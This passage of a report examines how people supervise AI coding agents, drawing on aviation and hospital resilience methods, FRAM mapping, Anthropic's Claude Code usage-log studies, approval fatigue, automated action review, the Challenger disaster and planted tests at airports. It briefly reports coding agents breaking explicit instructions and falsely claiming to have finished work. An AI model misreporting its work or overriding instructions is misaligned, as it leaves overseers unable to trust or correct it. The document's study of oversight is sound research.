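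The resulting strategies are concrete. Pilots listen to other crews on the shared radio frequency for signs that the plan will have to change. They prepare an alternative, decide in advance what would trigger it, and monitor their own workload. One crew reported a bird strike, which helped the aircraft behind and the controllers but only added to the crew's own work.

Ten of the 12 controllers said that they adapted in this way at least once every session at their position, and seven made decisions at least once a day that no written procedure specified. All 12 had filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe in detail what went well. They regarded adapting as what they were paid to do, and an engineer who refuses a bad command may well see the refusal the same way.

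The team also looked for these strategies in flight recorder data. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range, but they can choose when. In 980 departures from Barcelona, about half the crews did the check at the same 90-degree turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. None did it before they started to taxi. The researchers thought crews might wait for a point where they could see the runway and had little else to do, but they would have had to ask the pilots to be sure.

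An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers left the same question open, even with a much larger dataset of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. It found that only 12.4% of the flights fully complied with the published arrival route and altitudes. Some crews may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, but the flight tracks don't show the reasons.

American Airlines has built an observation programme around Safety-II. Its safety department's *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes 100 flights on which observers recorded how crews planned, adapted, coordinated and learned. In 58% of the entries, the observer saw no outside pressure that had prompted the behaviour, so a form that starts from threats would have little room for these cases.

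Looking for errors and looking for good practice proved hard to combine. The programme's two most senior observers had come from LOSA and needed about six months to get used to looking for good practice. A LOSA observer who helped check the data concluded that one person could not do both on the same flight. A deployer that wants to record both reviewers' slips and their useful habits should probably plan for separate observers, or at least separate sessions.

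### Methods from hospitals

Hospital researchers often start instead by asking what staff do when they don't have enough of something. British researchers developed one model for this, CARE (Concepts for Applying Resilience Engineering), in an emergency department and a unit for older people. According to *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025), a researcher using CARE looks for a mismatch between demand and capacity, records how staff adapt to it, and follows the adaptation to its outcome, good or bad.

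A second version, based on observations of hospital teams in five units, sorts the mismatches into communication, equipment, process, space, staffing and workflow. It sorts the adaptations into changing the process, moving resources, and working outside one's role. These categories give an observer specific things to look for. According to Birkeli and colleagues, the first CARE study showed that the model could be used to understand everyday work and propose improvements, but this does not show that patients did better.

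We suggest that an observer could apply CARE to the engineer's afternoon. The agent produces forty requests an hour and the engineer can properly read perhaps fifteen, which is a mismatch in workflow. The engineer's adaptation is to skim routine commands. The outcome includes both the deletion the engineer caught and a few requests that went through unread. A manager who knew this could slow the agent down, or let it read files without asking, instead of telling the engineer to concentrate.

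A related study of blood transfusion in three British hospitals used a very short interview. As staff carried out each step, researchers asked them about the biggest or most recent difficulty they had met there, what they had done about it, and how supportive their manager or department had been. Typical reasons for adapting were staff shortages, gaps in training and equipment problems. Two questions like these would take a reviewer only a few minutes.

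Longer interviews can recover the thinking behind a decision. Birkeli and colleagues describe a protocol that Hegde and colleagues tested in 2020 with staff from a variety of units in a large American hospital system. It has four stages, which an interviewer could use with the engineer roughly like this:

1. **Select a case.** The engineer picks the deletion request from that afternoon.
2. **Build a timeline.** Together they list what happened and mark the decision points. The agent finished its tests, proposed to clean up, and named a directory. The engineer stopped, checked the name and refused.
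3. **Deepen.** The interviewer asks what the engineer noticed first, what it brought to mind and what else seemed possible. The engineer remembers helping the colleague to find a file there in March.
4. **Ask "what if".** What if the colleague had used a different directory, or the request had been the fortieth in a row? What if the engineer had joined the company in April?

The last stage is especially useful when oversight has succeeded. The engineer may realise that a newer employee would have approved the deletion, so the company's protection depended on who was on shift. The company can then mark the directory as protected or move the records somewhere safer.

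Hegde's team found that the protocol revealed how staff monitored, anticipated and learned, even when the interview was not about a particular event. Hollnagel has also proposed questions about everyday work. Darby (2014), in *Right Flight*, quotes several from Hollnagel's book on Safety-II, including what people do when information is missing or they can't reach someone, and how often they change the way they work. He expects people to be less defensive about work that succeeded than about a failure.

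### Mapping a job with FRAM

Observations and interviews leave a researcher with a pile of separate details. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, is a way of working out how they fit together. The analyst first lists the functions, meaning the things that people or machines have to do for the work to succeed, and then describes up to six aspects of each one:

- **Input:** what starts the function, or what it works on.
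- **Output:** what it produces.
- **Precondition:** what has to be true before it can begin.
- **Resource:** what it needs or uses up.
- **Control:** what guides or limits it, such as a policy.
- **Time:** any deadline, duration or required order.

Two functions are linked when the output of one supplies the input, precondition, resource, control or time of the other. The analyst asks how each output varies on ordinary days, when it may come late or be less complete than usual. The analyst then follows the links to see whether the next function absorbs the variation or makes it worse. "Resonance" means that several small variations coincide and reinforce one another.

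In this invented example, the same engineer reviews an agent's change to the code that calculates invoices. (Using FRAM on people who review AI work is a proposal.) The written procedure has four steps: the agent submits a change, automated tests run, the engineer reads and approves the change, and the company releases it at five o'clock. After a few afternoons of watching and asking questions, an analyst adds a step that the procedure omits. When a change affects billing, the engineer spends about three minutes asking the colleague who wrote the original code whether the change looks right, and nobody records the conversation.

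| Function | Input | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the change | Engineer's request | Access to the code | Existing code | Agent's instructions | A few minutes | Proposed change |
| Run the tests | Proposed change | None | Set of tests | Test settings | A few minutes | Pass or fail |
| Review the change | Proposed change | Tests passed | Engineer's attention, colleague's opinion | Review policy | Before the release | Approval or refusal |
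| Take a second look | Engineer's question | Colleague is free | Colleague's memory of the code | None | About three minutes | Colleague's opinion |
| Release the change | Proposed change | Approval | Release software | Release schedule | Five o'clock | New code in use |

The agent's change rounds amounts correctly for invoices but incorrectly for refunds. The tests pass because nobody wrote one for refunds. On the engineer's screen, this pass looks the same as a pass from a complete set of tests.

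In the procedure, passing the tests is only a precondition for the review. The analyst has noticed that the engineer also uses the result to decide how closely to read, and tends to skim code that has passed. The missing test therefore lets the error through and also makes the engineer less likely to find it.

Then a customer asks for the release an hour early. The engineer has ten minutes instead of half an hour and relies even more on the tests. On most days this does no harm, because the colleague glances at the change and remembers that refunds go through the same function. But today the colleague is in a meeting. The engineer approves the change, and that evening the company sends out wrong refunds.

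A missing test, an early deadline and a colleague in a meeting are all ordinary. An investigator who started with the refunds would probably find the missing test, add it and close the case. Adding the test would be sensible, but the company still wouldn't know about the second look, which had been catching this kind of error for months.

The map shows that an approval under one person's name can depend on a colleague. A manager who moved that colleague to another team, or began ranking engineers by review speed, would weaken the check without changing the written procedure.

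It also shows that the tests and the review are not independent checks. Suppose the tests miss 20% of errors, and the engineer would miss 30% when reviewing without the test results. If the checks were independent, 6% of errors would get past both. But if the engineer skims code that has passed the tests, and misses 60% of the errors in it, 12% get through. These numbers are invented, and to find the real ones the company would have to measure how well engineers review code that has already passed.

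The company could now repair the process by writing tests for refunds, naming a second reviewer for billing changes, or allowing the engineer to delay a release. But if making the second look official turns a quick question into a form and a wait in a queue, engineers who are short of time may stop asking.

### The four resilience potentials

FRAM describes a particular job. Hollnagel has also proposed the Resilience Analysis Grid, which assesses whether an organisation can cope with change in general. It covers four "potentials", the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. NASA's interviewers used the same four to plan their questions. The definitions below follow Holbrook and colleagues, and the questions in the last column are proposals for a team that reviews AI output.

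| Potential | Meaning | Possible question for AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Knowing what to do about changes, disturbances and opportunities | When you don't understand a request, what can you do besides approve or refuse it? |
| Monitor | Knowing what to look for in the near term | Which requests make you slow down, and how do you notice that you have stopped reading? |
| Learn | Knowing what has happened and drawing the right lessons from it | What did the team change the last time someone stopped a harmful action? |
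| Anticipate | Knowing what to expect further ahead | What will become harder to check when the next version of the agent arrives? |

A team can be strong in one ability and weak in another. For example, the engineer responded well to the deletion request, but the team learned nothing from it if nobody else heard about it.

Hollnagel's grid has 79 proposed questions, according to *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations* by Billman, Hobbs and colleagues. In one, respondents rate how far awareness of risk is part of the organisation's culture, using six grades from "excellent" to "missing". A team could easily give itself a flattering grade.

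Billman's team at NASA ran its own survey of 90 airline pilots, asking about things they had done on their most recent flight. The pilots reported that about 21% of the flights were not "textbook", because something had come up that needed more thought than following standard procedures. The researchers were less happy with the rating scales, which can lead people towards an answer or encourage them to give the most respectable one. They concluded that such surveys may work better as prompts for discussion than as measurements. A deployer would be wise to use the grid the same way and to distrust any single resilience score.

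Billman and colleagues add that when people adapt well, bad designs and procedures can stay in place. If a team always copes with a confusing approval screen, nobody has a reason to fix it.

### When people know that someone is watching

A reviewer who normally skims can read everything while an observer is in the room. Airlines have worried about the same problem with pilots from the start. The FAA warns of "angel" performance, and Klinect and colleagues warn of pilots who "fake good performance". The Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) tries to prevent this mostly by building trust. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers, any crew can turn an observer away, and management agrees in writing with the pilots' union not to discipline anyone. After more than 2,200 flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot an airline had punished because of an observation.

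None of them measured how much pilots change their behaviour when observed. Observers did record errors on 80% of flights, so crews don't hide everything. But many of those errors were slips, which a pilot can't easily suppress, whereas a reviewer who usually skims can read carefully while being watched. A deployer could check for this by using its logs to compare how long the same reviewers take over approvals on observed and unobserved days.

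Anonymity will also be harder to promise than at an airline, which has hundreds or thousands of pilots. A company may have six people reviewing an agent's work, and their manager could probably guess which of them an observer had described. An outside analyst who reports only on patterns across the team would help somewhat.

### Work that happens on a screen

A cockpit suits observers because the two pilots have to talk to each other. When American Airlines first analysed its data, coordination between the pilots made up nearly half of the entries. Learning made up 7% of the final set, which the airline attributes to learning often being difficult to see. A reviewer working alone at a screen may say nothing all afternoon, which would leave an observer with less to record.

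Software teams have this difficulty even without AI. *If you don’t examine what worked, how will you know what works?*, a software engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, notes that colleagues rely on shared knowledge that never appears in their meetings, messages or code comments. People who support internal tools are regularly surprised by what others use those tools for.

One remedy is to replay a session and ask the reviewer to talk through it. Holbrook's 2024 simulation study used a version of this with pilots, giving them cues to help them remember what they did and asking what they had been thinking. Holbrook and colleagues caution that people partly reconstruct events when they recall them, so a reviewer who approved something in two seconds may sincerely give a reason they only thought of later.

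### Disagreements over coding

American Airlines tested how consistently its observers used their codes by having four of them code each entry in the same two written flight reports. All four chose the same code for the crew's behaviour in only 27% of cases, and at least three agreed in 42%. Differences in what they had seen could not explain the disagreement, because they all read the same text.

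The airline considered this a good result for a team with two members who had only two or three months' experience. The two veterans agreed nearly every time. The team then wrote a codebook with examples for each code, and when new observers joined in 2021, checkers had to correct only about 15% of their codes. A deployer should expect its first attempt to go badly and have two people code the same sessions before it trusts any trend.

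Consistent coding can still mislead. Across all the airline's entries, captains showed far more good practice when flying the aircraft than when monitoring, but the gap was much smaller when analysts looked only at time in the air. The airline's rules count the captain as the flying pilot whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and 44% of the entries came from time on the ground.

Coders may also judge an action by its outcome. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a rejected take-off, which is safer than continuing in some circumstances and more dangerous in others. Similarly, "refused the agent's request" should not automatically count as good oversight, because some refusals are mistakes.

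### The limits of maps and small samples

The number of possible links in a FRAM map grows quickly as functions are added, because the output of any function might supply any of five aspects of every other function. A map with *n* functions has 5 × *n* × (*n* − 1) possible links, which is 100 for the five functions in the invoice example and 1,900 for a job with twenty. Most of these links don't exist, but the analyst has to decide which ones do. Two observers at American Airlines who tried FRAM on everyday flying found it useful but "very detailed and time-consuming".

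The basic method doesn't include probabilities either. The invoice map shows how three ordinary conditions could combine, but not how often. Suppose tests are missing for 20% of billing changes, the deadline is tight for 30%, and the colleague is unavailable for 25%. If the three conditions are unrelated, they coincide for 1.5% of changes. But if busy days cause both the tight deadlines and the meetings, so that the colleague is unavailable for 80% of the rushed changes, they coincide for 4.8%. Someone using the map might think to ask about busy days, but the company would have to get the percentages from its records.

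Observation also takes a lot of time. The FAA recommends observing at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft, and each write-up takes three to four hours, so writing up 50 flights takes 150 to 200 hours. Ideally, according to the Surfing Complexity post, companies would employ sociologists or anthropologists to study everyday work, but they seldom give anyone time to examine it closely except after an incident. The post therefore recommends using incident reviews to ask what people did well, which takes little extra work.

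Even in a large study, observers would see few harmful actions, which are the cases that matter most. If they watched 50 review sessions with 40 actions up for approval in each, they would see 2,000 actions. About 20 of these would be harmful if the rate were one in a hundred, which is enough for a rough idea of how reviewers catch them, but only about two would be harmful if the rate were one in a thousand.

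## What usage logs show about everyday supervision of AI agents

Airlines also routinely analyse the kind of flight recorder data that Holbrook's team used, which covers far more flights than observers could. SKYbrary's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, an entry in an online aviation reference, defines the practice as the proactive use of data from routine flights to improve safety. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes a voluntary programme in which airlines remove identities from their data, combine it and share it so that the regulator can follow national trends. The FAA values such programmes for spotting bad trends before they cause an accident, and says they must also correct the problem and follow up on the correction.

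Companies that supply AI agents hold comparable records of ordinary sessions. A coding agent's log contains the user's requests and the agent's actions, and may also include approvals and interruptions. Such logs could supply the denominator that incident databases lack. But flight data are mostly measurements, such as speed and altitude, that software can compare with set limits, whereas session logs are mostly text. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a correction before anyone can count corrections.

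### How a model turns sessions into counts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its method for doing this without letting researchers read people's conversations. *Clio* (2024) introduced the tool, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the steps. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. Software counts the answers to questions with fixed options, such as whether the user stopped the agent. For open questions, such as why the user stopped it, software groups answers with similar meanings, and Claude briefly describes each group. The tool drops any group that contains too few conversations or users. Researchers receive only the descriptions and counts, which they can use to compare new users with experienced ones, or different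 users doing the same kind of task.

The engineer's refusal would probably end up in a large group with a description like "user corrects the agent's assumptions". The results would leave out the reason for it, which was the colleague's customer records. This protects the company's privacy, but it means logs are better at showing how often people step in than what they knew when they did.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation and don't allow "none", it will name one even in ordinary conversations. Anthropic warns that the descriptions tend toward the worst interpretation and that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. In its original checks, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description,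 but those checks covered conversation topics, not judgements about behaviour.

Errors of this kind are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a number. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public dataset, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

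### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The most detailed study of everyday supervision so far is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It used data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from the API, which other businesses use to build on Claude. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

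Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

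Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gain experience. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

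Most turns gave people little time to interrupt, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were getting longer. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January.

Claude also grouped the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 turns that it had ended itself. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
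|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
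| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first group of interruptions clearly includes people catching mistakes, and it also includes people supplying information they had left out. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, these interruptions rise from about 1.6% of turns (32% of 5%) to 2.9% (32% of 9%). The overall interruption rate therefore overstates how often people stop an agent because it made an error.

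Counting interruptions misses most of the corrections people make. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, people interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns, but they responded to about 46% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. Most of the visible oversight in these sessions came after the agent had stopped working.

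Developers often have to repeat their instructions to coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 cases in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these cases and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by saying that it had finished when it hadn't. The analysis leaves out developers who silently discarded the output or fixed the code themselves.

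### Clarifying questions and fewer interventions

An agent that asks when it is unsure reduces the burden on the person supervising it. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The company acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

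Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers they studied are early adopters who chose to share their logs, and the data cover later months, so both results could be right. But a deployer shouldn't count on an agent to ask before it does something its user would have refused.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. A better agent that needed less correction would explain both changes. But interventions would also have fallen if the agent made as many mistakes as before and staff noticed fewer of them. The higher success rate is evidence against this second explanation, though Claude judged success by reading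 the sessions and could have missed some of the same mistakes.

On the API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of all actions, or 8,000 in every million, appeared irreversible, so reviewing them afterward would be too late to undo them.

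### How expertise affects supervision

A person can use an agent for months and still know little about the task they give it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies users' knowledge of their tasks in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. Claude rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. By this measure, an accountant who has never written Python is an expert at a scripting task if they know exactly which rules the script must enforce.

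In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) and only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and which commands to run). Experts gave the agent more work at a time, with each prompt typically leading to about twelve actions, compared with about five for novices.

Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, users and models, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the original gap between five and twelve.

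Experts also got better results, even after Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task. About 15% of novice sessions ended in verified success, meaning the transcript showed evidence such as passing tests or committed code, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, while novices did so 4% of the time. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions, and everyone else gave up on 5 to 7%.

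This suggests that a reviewer needs a working knowledge of the subject more than long practice with the agent, and that deep mastery adds only a little. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may sound more expert because the session goes well. The researchers also could not see whether the code caused problems after the session ended.

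### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rejection rate for prompts. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, and its experiment with 1,053 paid testers supports this. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue".

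A high approval rate alone can't prove that a reviewer is inattentive, because a careful person who sees mostly harmless commands would also approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI in which an automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%.

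The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. The least cautious users may therefore contribute few approvals to the figure.

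The contrast with plans is more informative than either number alone, and it fits the finding that people make most of the planning decisions and leave execution to the agent. A plan describes several steps together before the agent has done the work, so a user can compare it with what they wanted and change it easily. A permission prompt shows one technical step in the middle of a job, and dozens more may follow.

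Interviews with developers support the same conclusion. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A study that counts only approvals and interruptions would miss the limits and planning, which can keep an agent from issuing a bad command.

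However, users may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach, and people who ask for a plan have already decided to review it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue, and that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If deployers recorded that distinction, their logs would be much easier to interpret.

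Good judgement about plans also can't replace attention to commands. The engineer would probably have approved a plan to "remove leftover test data", because the danger became visible only when the agent named the directory. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. But participants explicitly approved most of the overreach themselves, so asking them about every action didn't offer much protection either.

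Fewer people now face this choice. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. The February figures predate this change, and approval rates from before and after it will not be comparable because people now see different prompts.

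### Whether experienced users supervise better

The data in the February study are consistent with people learning when to trust an agent and when to stop it, but several less interesting explanations would produce the same numbers.

Part of the rise in interruptions could come from the switch to automatic approval. Someone who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a prompt, and the interruption rate does not include refusals. If a new user interrupts 5% of turns and refuses a prompt in another 6%, they stop the agent in 11% of turns. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns has a higher interruption rate but stops the agent less often.

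The amount of work in a turn also matters. If a new user's turns contain five actions and an experienced user's contain twelve, then interrupting 5% and 9% of turns, respectively, amounts to 1 interruption per 100 actions for the new user and 0.75 for the experienced one. The trend could therefore reverse if researchers counted interruptions per action. This is only an illustration, because the action counts come from novices and experts, who are not the same groups as new and experienced users.

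Some of the difference may also come from which users stay. In a group of 1,000 new users, 800 might interrupt 4% of their turns and 200 might interrupt 9%. If they all take the same number of turns, the average is 5%. If the 800 then stop using the product, the average rises to 9%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A real group would not split so neatly, but in this example the average rises as much as Anthropic observed, without any learning.

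The experienced users in the study were unusual. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so a user would have had to start about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750. These people probably differ from an employee who supervises an agent twice a week.

Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), a separate study of ordinary Claude chats, found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap shrank to about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points after further adjustments for things like country and choice of model, so differences in tasks explained some of the gap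 but not most of it. This is modest evidence that people improve with practice, but the data again left out people who had signed up early and left.

Nobody has shown that the extra interruptions were correct. Stopping an agent in the middle of a sound repair raises the rate as much as stopping it before it damages a database. Logs also record what people do but not what they notice. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code by the software analytics company Jellyfish, found that people were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the very longest turns. Jellyfish calls this low supervision, but someone who watched the screen closely without typing would presumably look the same in the data as someone who had left the room. The data also can't distinguish an interruption from a user adding context.

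Developers can keep more of an agent's code even when the results are worse. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when agents wrote nearly all the code they kept, compared with 56% when developers wrote some of it themselves. The agent's code may have been better, or people may have checked it less. A security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code that agents had written almost alone, which makes less checking the more plausible of the two explanations. The two groups may also have been building different things.

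### Data that would separate skill from complacency

Consider two invented users who each supervise 1,000 turns, 50 of which are going wrong:

| | Skilled user | Complacent user |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions of turns that were going wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Interruptions of turns that were going well | 50 | 85 |
| Share of bad turns caught | 80% | 10% |

Both users interrupt 9% of turns, so they score the same on Anthropic's measure. The complacent user does about as well as someone interrupting at random, who would catch 9% of the bad turns, or between four and five of them.

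To fill in the other rows, a company would need people who know the work to judge a sample of turns, including ones nobody interrupted, without knowing which ones users had stopped. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI models look for failures in 100,000 chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. Newer models failed less often on a sample of the same requests, but most of their failures would still have been hard to spot from the user's side of the conversation. Later evidence, such as bug reports and code that someone had to undo, would reveal some problems that both users and reviewers missed.

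The company should record refused prompts, edited plans and later corrections as well as interruptions, and calculate their rates per action as well as per turn. It could also log whether the user opened each proposed change before approving it. This would show when users approve changes without reviewing them, though not whether they understood the changes they opened.

Following the same people from their first session would show whether they change. If the users who stay were already interrupting 9% of turns in their first week, experience did not teach them to do it. Anthropic could also use its change of default to compare new users on different plans, because enterprise customers kept manual approval for a while after 14 August. If interruptions rose among new users on the other plans but not among new enterprise users, that would suggest that the settings explain much of what looks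 like growing skill.

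## Telling a real success from a failure nobody noticed

Most weeks of AI oversight end without a known incident, and a deployer that wants to learn from those weeks has to know why. The engineer may have stopped something harmful. The agent may have proposed nothing harmful, in which case approving everything unread would have worked just as well. A harmful command may have gone through and, by luck, done no damage. Or it may have done damage that nobody has found yet.

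| What happened | What the approval log shows | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer refused a harmful deletion | A refusal | Check what the directory held |
| The agent proposed nothing harmful | Approvals | Have someone else reread a sample of the approved commands |
| The engineer approved a harmful deletion, but a colleague happened to have a copy of the files | Approvals | Reread the sample and ask what would have happened without the copy |
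| The engineer approved a change that will corrupt next month's invoices | Approvals | Check the invoices next month |

The last three rows look identical in the log. An accident investigator knows something went wrong, but someone who studies successful work can pick a lucky team by mistake and teach its habits to everyone else.

### How safe returns misled NASA

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known case of people taking good outcomes as proof of safety. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that as the damage continued,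 the two organisations raised the amount they considered acceptable and kept flying. On 28 January 1986, Challenger took off in unusually cold weather and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who had broken the rules. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal a departure from what they expected.

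In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings didn't alarm the people who saw them. After a flight with ring damage, the next often had little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage came in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed a normal part of how the machine worked. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the rings were no threat, and because everyone had followed the procedure, they felt they had done all they could.

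NASA had a formal review before every launch, but the reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. After the coldest flight before Challenger, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that raised temperature as a concern. By the top level of review, it had shrunk to a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. Vaughan found the same pattern in the loss of Columbia in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it.

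NASA officials had noted that erosion on an earlier flight went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He argued that the designers never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Until someone understood the cause, nobody could rule out that the next flight would erode a ring three times as deeply. He compared relying on past flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

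The engineer's skimming could go the same way. After it has worked for weeks, it seems safe, and the engineer begins to skim deletions too. Hollnagel and colleagues would call the original habit an adaptation, and Vaughan's term may fit the later one, but the engineer would probably not notice when one became the other. NASA's engineers also had an advantage that most deployers lack, because they could recover the boosters after a successful flight and measure the damage. A careless approval that does no harm leaves nothing to measure unless someone rereads the command.

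Successful flights did contain the information NASA needed. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the cold. The managers compared temperatures only for the flights on which rings had been damaged, and saw no pattern. According to the Presidential Commission, a comparison of all the flights would have shown one:

| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with ring damage |
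|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 tries. The cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. The managers had left out the 17 undamaged flights, which they needed to compare how often damage occurred at different temperatures.

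### Planted tests at airports

Rereading approved commands can uncover some mistakes, but most samples will contain few harmful commands. In a planted test, the tester avoids this problem by putting a known bad case among ordinary ones and recording whether the reviewer notices it.

Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. When a security officer flags a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. Under EU rules, officers who find too few of the planted threats must retrain, and at many airports they must also pass a test before they resume screening.

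Planted tests are useful only if they predict how people deal with real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Officers who scored higher on the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in score.

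The officers also found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that an officer who scores 90% on planted images will catch 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing officers, or for tracking a group over time, than for estimating how many threats get through.

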